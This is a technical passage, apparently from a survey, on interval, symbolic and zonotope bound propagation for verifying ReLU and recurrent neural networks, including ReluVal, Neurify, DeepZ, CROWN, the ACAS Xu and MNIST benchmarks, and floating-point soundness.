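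A ReLU violates that condition. On [−w, w] its slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so the slope interval is [0, 1] however small w becomes. The mean value form around 0 gives [0, 1] · [−w, w] = [−w, w], but the true range is [0, w]. The excess is w, so halving the width of the box only halves the excess. Plain evaluation of a single ReLU has no excess. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the slope interval is [−1, 1]. The mean value form gives [−w, w] and plain evaluation gives [0, 2w]. The true range is again [0, w], so both have an excess of w.

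If a box contains no kink and the computed bounds show that every neuron is stable, the network is affine there, so its gradient is a single vector and the mean value form is exact. Sufficiently small boxes around almost any point have this property. Neumaier stresses that an approximation order has to hold for boxes in any position, because a method that subdivides its input cannot keep the centre fixed. Exactness on these small boxes therefore does not establish an order higher than 2. Some boxes will straddle a kink, and for them the order is 1. ReluVal computes bounds on the gradient, but it uses them to guide splitting and to detect monotonicity.

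### Symbolic intervals in ReluVal

ReluVal reduces dependency by keeping bounds as linear expressions in the inputs for as long as possible. Wang and colleagues explain this with a five-neuron network that computes a steering angle from a distance x in [4, 6] and an approach angle y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x + y), and the output is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20.

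IBP bounds the hidden neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11]. The ReLUs leave both intervals unchanged, and the subtraction gives [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22], so the proof fails because of dependency.

Symbolic propagation goes through the same layers:

1. It stores the expressions 2x + 3y and x + y for the hidden neurons.
2. It inserts the input ranges to check that both expressions are always positive, so both pass through their ReLUs unchanged.
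3. It subtracts the expressions, which gives x + 2y.
4. It inserts the input ranges again and obtains [6, 16].

This is the true range, and it proves the property. According to the path formula for affine layers, the cancellation removed an excess of 12, with 4 from x and 8 from y.

In general, each neuron has two linear expressions, one that bounds it from below and one from above. A positive weight multiplies the lower expression to give a lower bound and the upper expression to give an upper bound. A negative weight swaps them. Affine layers therefore add no excess of their own. At a ReLU, the program calculates the range of each expression over the input box and applies one of these rules:

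- If the upper expression is never positive, both expressions become 0.
- If the lower expression is never negative, both stay as they are.
- Otherwise, the lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression stays if it is never negative, and becomes its own largest value if it is.

Wang and colleagues use the term "concretization" for replacing an expression with a number. This is necessary in the last case because a ReLU's output is never negative, so an expression that drops below zero is no longer an upper bound. Concretization discards the neuron's relation to the inputs, so later layers have no terms from that relation to cancel.

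Neurify, a later verifier from the same group, keeps a linear expression even for an unstable neuron. Suppose that the neuron's input z ranges over [l, u], with l negative and u positive. Its output then lies between two parallel lines, u/(u − l) · z and u/(u − l) · (z − l). Substituting the neuron's expression for z gives linear bounds in the network's inputs. The table compares the two rules on the steering example, on a network for max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), and on a difference that is always zero:

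| Function | Inputs | IBP | ReluVal's rule | Neurify's lines | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | [4, 6] and [1, 5] | [0, 22] | [6, 16] | [6, 16] | [6, 16] |
| max(x, y) | [0, 1] each | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 only |

For the last two functions, ReluVal's rule is no better than IBP because it concretizes every unstable neuron.

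*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) describes another improvement in Neurify. In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper expressions differ and have their own ranges, so Neurify calculates a separate line for each. For example, a neuron's interval may be [−5, 3] while its upper expression ranges only over [−1, 3]. The upper line then starts at −1 instead of −5, which lowers the bound from 1.875 to 0.75 where the expression equals 0.

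The last row of the table shows a remaining dependency. Neurify uses the upper line for one copy of ReLU(z) and the lower line for the other, as if the neuron could be at both limits at once. Kern and colleagues give some unstable neurons a fresh variable v, an idea from the earlier tool NeuroDiff, so the difference becomes v − v, which cancels to 0. But a fresh variable also replaces the inputs it depends on, so they can no longer cancel against other terms, and it makes every later expression longer. Kern and colleagues therefore limit the number of fresh variables per layer and give them first to the neurons with the widest ranges. They also choose the lower line for each unstable neuron, either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area. The next section covers two other ways to keep such relations, affine forms and back-substitution.

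Symbolic bounds lose much of their advantage as the input box widens, because more neurons become unstable. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* measures this on six networks, using a method that keeps separate lower and upper expressions but sets the lower one to 0 at unstable neurons. The method's output intervals were on average about nine times narrower than those of plain interval arithmetic when the input intervals had width 0.02, but only about 2.5 times narrower when they had width 0.1.

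### Splitting the input

A verifier can always divide the input box, bound the output on each part and take the union. In the steering example, cutting y at 3 gives output intervals of [2, 16] and [6, 20], so IBP alone proves the limit of 20. Cutting x at 5 instead gives [1, 20] and [2, 21], and the proof fails because the upper bound of 21 exceeds the limit.

ReluVal chooses which input to split by bounding the gradient. It starts from the last layer's weights and works backwards. At each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the neuron is active, by 0 if it is inactive and by the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable. It then multiplies by the previous layer's weights. For each input, it multiplies the largest possible absolute slope by the width of the input's interval. Interval analysts call this product the smear. In the example, x has slope 1 and width 2, while y has slope 2 and width 4. The smears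 are 2 and 8, so ReluVal would split y.

The same gradient bounds can make a cut unnecessary. If the slope in one input never changes sign, the output takes its extreme values at the ends of that input's interval, so the verifier can replace the interval with its two endpoints. In the steering example, both slopes are positive, so the output ranges from 6 at (4, 1) to 16 at (6, 5).

Wang and colleagues prove that enough splitting makes the excess width as small as desired. If the input box has width w and each input's interval is cut into N equal parts, the excess width is at most 2Lw/N. L is a Lipschitz constant for IBP, so it limits how much IBP can widen a box. It can be much larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, just as repeated boxing widened Moore's rotating square. Wang and colleagues expect splitting to converge faster on robust networks because these have small Lipschitz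 constants, but that follows only if L is small too.

The number of boxes is the larger problem. The published formula for the union includes only N boxes, the ones along the diagonal of the input space. Covering the whole space with d inputs takes N^d boxes. To reduce the excess by a factor of 1,024, a method of order 1 needs N = 1,024, and a method of order 2 needs N = 32:

| Inputs | Boxes at order 1 | Boxes at order 2 |
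|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 5 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 10^2360 | 10^1180 |

In one test, ReluVal fixed four of the five ACAS Xu inputs and split the range of distances from 400 to 10,000 into 262,144 (2^18) pieces. It proved that the network gives the right advisory at every distance up to about 6,402 and found violations beyond that. Splitting all five inputs this finely would take 2^90 pieces, or about 10^27.

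Verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting only the boxes on which the proof still fails. The remaining boxes tend to gather where the true output comes closest to the limit. Kearfott and Du analyzed the same difficulty, known as the cluster effect, near a minimum in global optimization. According to Neumaier, the number of small boxes that a method of order 2 leaves near the minimum grows exponentially with the dimension, and methods of lower order do worse.

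Symbolic bounds and splitting work well together because the bounds become exact once a box is small enough for every neuron to be stable, and that box then needs no further splitting. With plain IBP, the excess shrinks as the boxes do but may never disappear.

### ReluVal's results and the current state of ACAS Xu

In 2018 Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, a leading verifier that uses a logic solver instead of bounds. The times below are totals over all the networks to which a property applies:

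| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unfinished after 5.1 days | 4.1 hours |
| 2 | 34.3 hours | 32.6 hours |
| 4 | 3.9 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| 7 | unfinished after 24 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 6.6 hours | 11 seconds |

Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times, but individual speed-ups ranged from almost nothing on property 2 to more than 24,000 times on one of the properties they added. Parallel hardware probably helped, since ReluVal can check its boxes independently. ReluVal also rounds outwards, and Wang and colleagues found that some of the violations Reluplex had reported were only rounding errors.

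They also measured what each component contributed. Symbolic intervals reduced the average number of successive cuts by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. Halving the number of successive cuts can save this much time because each further level of cuts can double the number of boxes. Halving a depth of 40, for example, reduces the possible number of boxes from about 10^12 to about 10^6. Choosing cuts by smear reduced the time by 96%, and the monotonicity check by 17%.

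On an MNIST network with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by at most 1, and 721 when it could change by at most 2. As the allowed change grew further, the share fell quickly towards zero and timeouts increased.

The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer challenges the best verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 combinations of a network and a property, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them. Two much simpler entries show how far the individual remedies get:

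| Tool | Method | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck | tighter bounds with splitting | 139 | 47 |
| Agate | IBP with input splitting | 85 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 54 | 38 |

Agate's zero comes from a bug that spoiled its counterexamples, but its proofs are still informative. Agate, using plain IBP with enough splitting, proved 61% of the true properties, while SuperSimple, using much tighter bounds without splitting, proved 39%. The comparison is rough because only Agate had a graphics processor, but it fits the expectation that splitting is unusually effective with five inputs.

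The leading tools combine symbolic bounds with input splitting. PyRAT propagates zonotopes and splits the inputs of small networks. In an ACAS Xu example, MathWorks runs α,β-CROWN with input splitting and linear bounds whose slopes the program optimizes.

Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites the networks from existing problems, some of them from ACAS Xu, so that stable neurons become unstable. The new networks compute the same functions, but their properties are harder to prove.

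### Cutting along a neuron's boundary

ReluVal splits input boxes only parallel to the input axes, but the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive regions is rarely parallel to an axis. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) illustrates the problem with a network that computes max(x, y) for x and y in [0, 1], where the task is to prove that the output is at most 1. The neuron ReLU(y − x) switches between active and inactive along the diagonal x = y, so it remains unstable in any box that the diagonal passes through.

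For a box in the corner at x = y = 1 with sides s and t, Neurify's lines give an upper bound of 1 + st/(s + t). This is above 1 however small the sides are, so axis-parallel cuts can never complete the proof. If the limit were 1.01, a corner box with sides of 0.02 would be small enough. Gradient bounds also settle this example, because neither slope can be negative and so the maximum must be at x = y = 1. This argument doesn't apply when a slope can change sign.

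Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts the square along the diagonal instead. Where y is at least x, the neuron is active and the output is x + (y − x) = y. Where y is less than x, the neuron is inactive and the output is x. Both outputs are at most 1, so one cut is enough.

Each half of the square is a triangle, but DCut computes bounds with a method that works on boxes. It therefore rotates the coordinates until the cut is parallel to an axis and encloses the triangle in a box. This box is larger than the triangle, which is the wrapping effect again, and using it alone gives an upper bound of 1.5. DCut then returns to the original coordinates while still treating the neuron as active, which lowers the bound to 1. A linear programming solver finds the limits of each rotated box. The linear programs stay small because they involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far. Neurify can also split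 on a neuron's state, but Hjort and Rezine point out that it has to encode the whole network as a linear program.

In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper expressions differ, and a cut can produce three parts. The neuron is certainly active where its lower expression is positive and certainly inactive where its upper expression is negative. In between, its state is unknown.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of cases. For one network, it proved property 3 with 64 verified subproblems, against 33,000 for ReluVal. For another network and property 1, the counts were 17,532 and 621,592. The hyperplanes may not account for all of this reduction, because DCut also uses Neurify's tighter lines and reuses bounds from earlier steps. Solving the linear programs takes time, and DCut was faster than ReluVal in only 11.6% of cases, although it finished in under ten seconds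 in about nine cases out of ten.

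## Image classifiers bounded by affine arithmetic and zonotopes

Input splitting is impractical for an MNIST image with 784 pixels, so a verifier for image classifiers needs bounds that are narrow on the whole input box. It can narrow them by recording how the neurons in a layer depend on each other. Affine arithmetic, which Comba and Stolfi introduced in 1993 for computer graphics, records these dependencies with linear expressions.

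### Affine arithmetic

Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, replace each interval with an affine form,

x0 + x1·ε1 + x2·ε2 + … + xn·εn.

The number x0 is the centre, and each noise symbol εi stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The coefficient xi gives the size of that source of uncertainty. The form's range is the centre plus or minus |x1| + … + |xn|. An input interval [a, b] becomes its midpoint plus half its width times a new noise symbol.

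Different quantities can share a symbol, which has the same value in all of them. The joint values that a list of affine forms can take make up a zonotope, a sum of line segments with one segment per symbol. Kühn used zonotopes to counter the wrapping effect. *Out of the Shadows* (2025), a paper on network verification, describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube.

To apply an affine layer, the program multiplies and adds the coefficients of each noise symbol separately, which introduces no overestimation. For example, the inputs x, y and z can serve as the noise symbols in A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z if they range over [−1, 1]. The x and y terms cancel in A + B, leaving 2 + z, which has the range [1, 3], while IBP computes [−5, 9]. For a chain of affine layers of any length, the final intervals form the optimal box.

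To handle a nonlinear operation, the program chooses an affine function close to the true one, bounds the largest difference between them, and adds that bound as the coefficient of a new symbol. In Kearfott's example, x(x − 1) on [0, 1], substituting x = 1/2 + ε1/2 gives −1/4 + ε1²/4. Standard affine multiplication replaces ε1² with a new symbol ε2 and keeps the coefficient, which gives −1/4 + ε2/4, or [−1/2, 0]. The true range is [−1/4, 0] and plain interval arithmetic gives [−1, 0], so the excess width falls from 3/4 to 1/4.

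The new symbol loses information because later operations treat ε2 as independent of ε1, although it equals ε1². Replacing ε1² with ε2 also discards the fact that a square cannot be negative, which can make the bounds looser than those of interval arithmetic. Rump and Kashiwagi (2015), in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, square the form 2 + ε1, whose range is [1, 3]. Affine arithmetic gives 4 + 4ε1 + ε2, with the range [−1, 9], while interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [1, 9]. A program can then compute the reciprocal from the interval but not from the affine form, whose range contains zero.

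Rounding also needs more care in affine arithmetic than in interval arithmetic. Enlarging a coefficient would widen that form's range, but it would also change how the form relates to every other form that shares the symbol. Stolfi and de Figueiredo therefore keep the rounded coefficients and add a new symbol whose coefficient bounds the sum of the rounding errors.

### The rule for an unstable ReLU

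A stable ReLU needs no new symbol, since an active neuron keeps its affine form and an inactive one becomes 0. For an unstable neuron, let the input form z have the range [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The standard rule follows in three steps:

1. The graph of the ReLU is convex, so it lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). This line is λ(z − l), with slope λ = u/(u − l).
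2. The parallel line through the origin, λz, lies on or below the graph, because λ is between 0 and 1.
3. The vertical gap between the two lines is −λl = −ul/(u − l). The line halfway between them is λz + μ, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and the ReLU differs from it by at most μ.

The output form is therefore λz + μ + μ·ε_new. The program multiplies the centre and all old coefficients by λ, adds μ to the centre and appends the new symbol with coefficient μ.

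Neurify encloses a ReLU between the same two lines but keeps them as separate bounds. If one neuron's output reaches a later subtraction along two paths, as in ReLU(z) − ReLU(z), affine arithmetic subtracts identical forms and gets 0, while Neurify gets [−0.5, 0.5]. Affine arithmetic loses this advantage if two separate neurons compute the same value, because it gives each neuron its own new symbol.

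In 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues proved in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that this slope minimizes the area of the parallelogram around the graph. For a flatter slope s, the upper line must pass through (u, u), and the area is (1 − s)·u·(u − l), which falls as s rises. For a steeper slope, the upper line must pass through (l, 0), and the area is −s·l·(u − l), which rises with s. The area is therefore smallest at s = u/(u − l), where it equals −ul. This is twice the area of the convex hull and always less than u(u − l), the area of IBP's box.

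The relaxation with the smallest area does not give the narrowest interval. The neuron's output form ranges over [ul/(u − l), u], so its lower limit is negative even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For z in [−1, 1], the range is [−1/2, 1], compared with [0, 1] for IBP.

As with centred forms, the kink slows convergence. On [−w, w], μ is w/4, so halving the input interval only halves the approximation error.

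### Why neither zonotopes nor boxes always win

The pair of neurons that compute |x| and x shows both effects. With x = ε1 in [−1, 1], both neurons have λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4, so their output forms are

ReLU(x) = 1/4 + ε1/2 + ε2/4 and ReLU(−x) = 1/4 − ε1/2 + ε3/4.

In the sum, ε1 cancels and leaves 1/2 + ε2/4 + ε3/4, which gives the exact range [0, 1]. The difference is ε1 + ε2/4 − ε3/4, which gives [−1.5, 1.5], wider than IBP's exact [−1, 1]. The range is too wide because affine arithmetic treats ε2 and ε3 as independent, although both equal 2|x| − 1 and should cancel.

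A third combination of the same neurons gives a function for which each method misses a different end of the range:

| Formula | Function | IBP | Zonotope | Intersection | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | \|x\| | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | x | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 3ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2\|x\| + x | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |

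Both intervals contain the true range, so their intersection does too. In the last row, the intersection takes its lower limit from IBP and its upper limit from the zonotope, and is narrower than either interval.

Changing the slope cannot replace the intersection. If both neurons use a slope s between 0 and 1/2, the bounds become [0, 2(1 − s)] for |x| and [−(1 + s), 1 + s] for x. A slope of 0 reproduces IBP, and a slope of 1/2 gives the standard zonotope. Increasing s tightens the bounds on |x| but loosens the bounds on x.

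Rump and Kashiwagi store an interval with every affine form and use the intersection of the two ranges whenever they approximate a nonlinear function. They credit the idea to de Figueiredo and Stolfi, and their results are never worse than those of ordinary interval arithmetic. Intersecting the ranges at every layer can help more than intersecting only the final bounds. Suppose a second ReLU receives the output of ReLU(x). The affine form alone gives an input range of [−1/2, 1], so the second ReLU counts as unstable and adds another error. The interval [0, 1] shows that the second ReLU is active, so the affine form passes through unchanged.

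Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes a scheme that combines IBP and linear bounds by taking the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit for each neuron. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) includes code for a method that stores an interval, a pair of linear bounds and an affine form for every neuron.

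Intersecting intervals tightens the limits of individual neurons but does not change their affine forms. A constrained zonotope can store the extra information as linear inequalities on the noise symbols. For the two neurons above, requiring both outputs to be nonnegative makes the bounds on |x| and x exact. Affine layers work as before, but finding a neuron's range now requires solving a linear program. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), which uses zonotopes to bound the errors from low-precision arithmetic, notes the same trade-off between tighter bounds and more computation.

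A hybrid zonotope also includes symbols that can only be −1 or 1. One such symbol can represent whether a ReLU is active, so the neuron needs no approximation, but each added symbol can double the number of cases. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) therefore limits the number of these symbols. It ranks the ReLUs in all layers by the area of their convex hulls and treats only those with the largest areas exactly.

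### DeepZ

Singh and colleagues built the ReLU rule into a verifier called DeepZ. An earlier verifier, AI2, also used zonotopes, but its generic ReLU approximation was slower and less precise. To apply a ReLU to a neuron, DeepZ changes only that neuron's affine form, so the time per ReLU grows linearly with the number of symbols.

For the sigmoid and tanh, DeepZ uses the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. Unlike the rule for an unstable ReLU, this keeps the neuron's output range exact, from the function's value at l to its value at u. But every sigmoid or tanh neuron whose input can vary needs a new symbol, because these functions have no straight sections.

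Singh and colleagues tested robustness on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The table lists large ReLU networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses computed bounds during training:

| Dataset and network | Hidden neurons | ε | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
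| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

These times are short enough to make zonotopes practical for networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu. However, the proof rates depend heavily on how the network was trained. DeepZ proved more properties on small CIFAR-10 convolutional networks with defensive training than on one without, but the defences made little difference for a fully connected network.

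Like symbolic bounds, affine forms lose much of their advantage as the input box widens. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* compares them with IBP and with separate lower and upper expressions on fully connected networks:

| Network | Input width | IBP | Affine forms | Separate expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.02 | 1,089 | 9.35 | 124 |
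| 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.1 | 5,385 | 843 | 2,260 |
| 6 layers of 500 | 0.02 | 35.2 | 0.19 | 2.83 |
| 6 layers of 500 | 0.1 | 316 | 132 | 102 |

Across all six networks, affine forms reduced the average width by a factor of about 109 for the narrower inputs but only about 6 for the wider ones. In the last row, affine forms are looser than the separate expressions. On a graphics processor, the affine calculation for the 1,024-neuron network took about four times as long as IBP.

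The paper reports far narrower outputs for a third method, which it calls symbolic propagation. For the six-layer network and the wider inputs, the width is 0.41 instead of 132. But the symbolic method adds a variable between 0 and −λl at each unstable ReLU, which describes the same set as μ + μ·ε_new, so the two methods should give the same bounds in exact arithmetic. The difference therefore probably comes from the implementations and is weak evidence for the symbolic method.

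### Working backwards with DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) and CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) use linear bounds without noise symbols. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) describes CROWN as an efficient but incomplete method for finding a lower bound on the classifier's margin. DeepPoly works in much the same way.

Both methods give each unstable ReLU a lower line and an upper line. To find an upper bound on an output, the program works backwards:

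1. It writes the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. It substitutes the affine layer before those neurons and adds up the coefficients of each earlier neuron.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, then inserts their ranges.

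For a lower bound, the program swaps the two lines. Terms can cancel each time it adds up coefficients, before it chooses a line for the earlier neuron. If a neuron contributes h along one path and −h along another, the two terms cancel. ReluVal and Neurify work forwards, so they must replace h with bounds before the subtraction.

The upper line is the same as in DeepZ, but the lower line can have a different slope. The code from *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* chooses 0 or z by area, as Kern and colleagues do. For an interval such as [−1, 1], the areas are equal, but the bounds are not:

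| Function | Lower line 0 | Lower line z | Zonotope | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |

For the upper bound on x, for instance, the program replaces ReLU(x) with (x + 1)/2. If the lower line of ReLU(−x) is 0, the result is (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1. If that line is −x, the result is (3x + 1)/2, which reaches 2. The better line depends on how the neuron's output is used later, so the area of a single neuron's enclosure is not enough to choose it. Optimizing the slope, as α,β-CROWN does, can therefore tighten the final bound.

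The lines depend on l and u, so the program must bound every hidden layer before the output. If it traces each layer's bounds back to the input, a network with ten affine layers takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 layer steps. A zonotope verifier takes ten, but each step must update the coefficients of all the noise symbols.

### Doubletons and affine arithmetic against IBP

Krukowski and colleagues approached the problem from the literature on differential equations. They adapted affine arithmetic and doubletons, the sets that Lohner-type solvers use, and compared both with IBP. A doubleton consists of all points

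x + Cr + Qq,

where x is a centre, r and q range over fixed boxes, and C and Q are matrices. Cr is the initial uncertainty after a linear approximation of the network, and Qq is the accumulated error.

An affine layer multiplies x, C and Q by its weight matrix and adds its bias to x, so it causes no excess. A ReLU layer produces new errors, which the program has to combine with the old ones. It can use Lohner's QR method, which encloses both in a rotated box. Affine arithmetic instead gives each new error its own symbol, so it has to store more coefficients but never has to enclose the old errors in a box.

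Lohner's method suits networks less well than differential equations, partly because a network's layers have different widths, while a solver works in a fixed number of dimensions. The matrix that carries the old errors may therefore not be square, so the inverse that the parallelepiped method needs may not exist. Krukowski and colleagues avoid this problem with a QR factorisation, using only a square block of the matrix when a layer is narrower than the one before it.

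They also point out that a small time step barely changes the solver's axes, whereas a network layer can turn and stretch a set by any amount. ReLUs also have a kink, where the error of a linear approximation shrinks more slowly than for a smooth equation. The computation time grows with the cube of the largest layer width, so doubling that width makes the computation take about eight times as long.

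Krukowski and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They also trained a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons on Digits, a set of 8 × 8 images. They used ordinary training for some networks and IBP training for others. The test points lay near the boundary between two classes, on line segments joining images of different classes. They drew a box around each point and measured the widest interval among the predicted class probabilities. As a reference, they ran 1,000 random points from the box through the network and found the smallest box containing the outputs.

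Doubletons and affine arithmetic gave nearly identical bounds, both much narrower than IBP's. Even for moderate perturbations, IBP often returned intervals of width 1, which allow any probability from 0 to 1. On medium and large MNIST networks, the affine bounds were close to the sampled box, which is good evidence that they are tight, because the optimal box must lie between the two. IBP training with larger perturbations narrowed the gap between IBP and the other methods but made the networks harder to train to a satisfactory accuracy.

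Affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster than doubletons on large networks. Doubletons took unacceptably long even for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic. Their comparison omits DeepZ and CROWN, so it shows the advantage over IBP but not over the verifiers already in use.

Krukowski and colleagues also use a different ReLU rule from DeepZ's. Their rule has a parameter τ and matches DeepZ's exactly when τ = 1, but they recommend a value near λ = u/(u − l), which they found by experiment. With τ = λ, the slope becomes λ² and the new noise term becomes (1 + λ)μ. For z in [−1, 1], the slope falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the noise coefficient rises from 1/4 to 3/8. The bounds on |x| and x are then [0, 1.5] and [−1.25, 1.25], halfway between those of DeepZ and IBP. This choice may work well on their networks, but neither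 of these bounds is exact.

Earlier work contradicts Krukowski and colleagues, who describe wrapping in neural networks as previously unexplored and believe their approach is the first to deal with rounding errors and obtain guaranteed bounds. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* discussed the wrapping effect for neural controllers in 2023. Singh and colleagues' DeepZ used zonotopes to carry sets exactly through affine layers in 2018, although they did not call the problem wrapping. DeepZ also accounted for rounding by storing each coefficient as an interval, rounding the endpoints outwards and adding error terms. The use of doubletons for networks does appear to be new, as does the proof that boxes grow exponentially under random orthogonal layers.

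### Reducing the number of noise symbols

A zonotope starts with one symbol per uncertain input and gains one at every unstable ReLU. If p symbols reach an affine layer, the program must apply the weight matrix to p lists of coefficients, while IBP only needs a centre and a radius. DeepZ's running time on the smaller MNIST convolutional network rose from 5 to 17 seconds as ε grew from 0.1 to 0.3 because more neurons became unstable.

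The training method therefore affects the amount of computation as well as the bounds. If a network with 88,500 hidden neurons had the shares of unstable neurons that Han and Kim measured, the analysis would add about 1,300 symbols after IBP training and about 14,800 after adversarial training.

Kühn limited this growth by boxing some of the line segments. Boxing replaces any number of segments with one per coordinate, whose length is the sum of the absolute values of the old coefficients in that coordinate. According to *RAZeR* (2026), the usual methods either box segments or absorb surplus ones into those that remain.

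The loss from boxing depends on which segments the program selects. In the example with |x| and x, the outputs of the two neurons form a zonotope with three segments:

- ε1: (1/2, −1/2)
- ε2: (1/4, 0)
- ε3: (0, 1/4)

Boxing the segments of ε2 and ε3 loses no precision, because they are already parallel to the axes. If the program boxes all three segments, each neuron has a single symbol with coefficient 3/4, and ε1 can no longer cancel in the sum. The bound on |x| then widens from [0, 1] to [−1, 2], which is wider than IBP's [0, 2]. The segments of new ReLU symbols always start parallel to an axis, but the next affine layer usually tilts them.

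Most reduction methods are based only on how tightly the new set encloses the current one. RAZeR also accounts for how later steps will change the set, and chooses between boxing and absorption for each segment.

Keeping more symbols has diminishing returns. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) tests this on networks that predict the state of a physical system, where each output set becomes the next input set. Raising the zonotope's order (the number of segments per dimension) from 20 to 200 made the sets after 20 time steps about ten times smaller, but most of that improvement came before order 100. The remaining overestimation must then come mostly from the activation functions, where keeping more symbols does not help.

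Reduction also matters for properties that cover more than a small neighbourhood of one image. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends zonotopes to such properties and likewise adds one symbol per unstable ReLU. Larger input regions tend to make more neurons unstable and therefore add more symbols.

### When the deployed network computes something else

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. DeepZ's outward rounding guarantees only theoretical soundness.

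The two can differ because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 rounds to 1,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 1,000 gives 0. Subtracting 1,000 first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors, software libraries and batch sizes can all change the order in which a network adds its terms. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still perform a different calculation.

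To test the consequences, Szász and colleagues modified an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour changed with the precision or the order of its additions. One version was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% at another. They ran eight verifiers, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and members of the CROWN family, on the modified networks. Every verifier missed the change triggered by precision and the hardest of the three triggered by the order of additions. DeepZ and DeepPoly detected the two easier order-based changes, but Szász and colleagues attribute detection of the second to luck, because neither method guarantees it.

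These networks were built to deceive a verifier, so the results do not imply that rounding often changes the answers of ordinary classifiers. The hardest order-based change also never occurred in the eight computing environments tested. But the precision-based change did occur, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the network in use, especially if it comes from an untrusted source.

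Interval bounds can be sound in practice if the deployed program always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses that same order, precision and rounding rules. Another approach is to verify the program's code directly, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools that do this and notes that they scale poorly to large networks, while the best verifiers for idealised networks can handle more than a million neurons.

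## Recurrent networks: the same layer applied many times

A feedforward classifier applies each layer once, so its depth limits how often IBP draws a new box. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the slices of a recording, and applies the same layer at every step. It stores what it has read in a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, which it updates with each new input x(t):

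h(t) = φ(Wh(t−1) + Ux(t) + b).

Here W is the matrix of recurrent weights, U is the matrix of input weights, b is the bias, and φ is an activation function, often tanh. After the last step, an affine layer turns the hidden state into the output.

Unrolling a recurrent network means copying its layer once for every step. This gives a feedforward network whose hidden layers all have the same weights, with a new input entering at each layer, so verifiers for feedforward networks can run on it. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* that the unrolled network for a sequence of several hundred steps is several hundred times as large as the original, and that the time needed for exact verification can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

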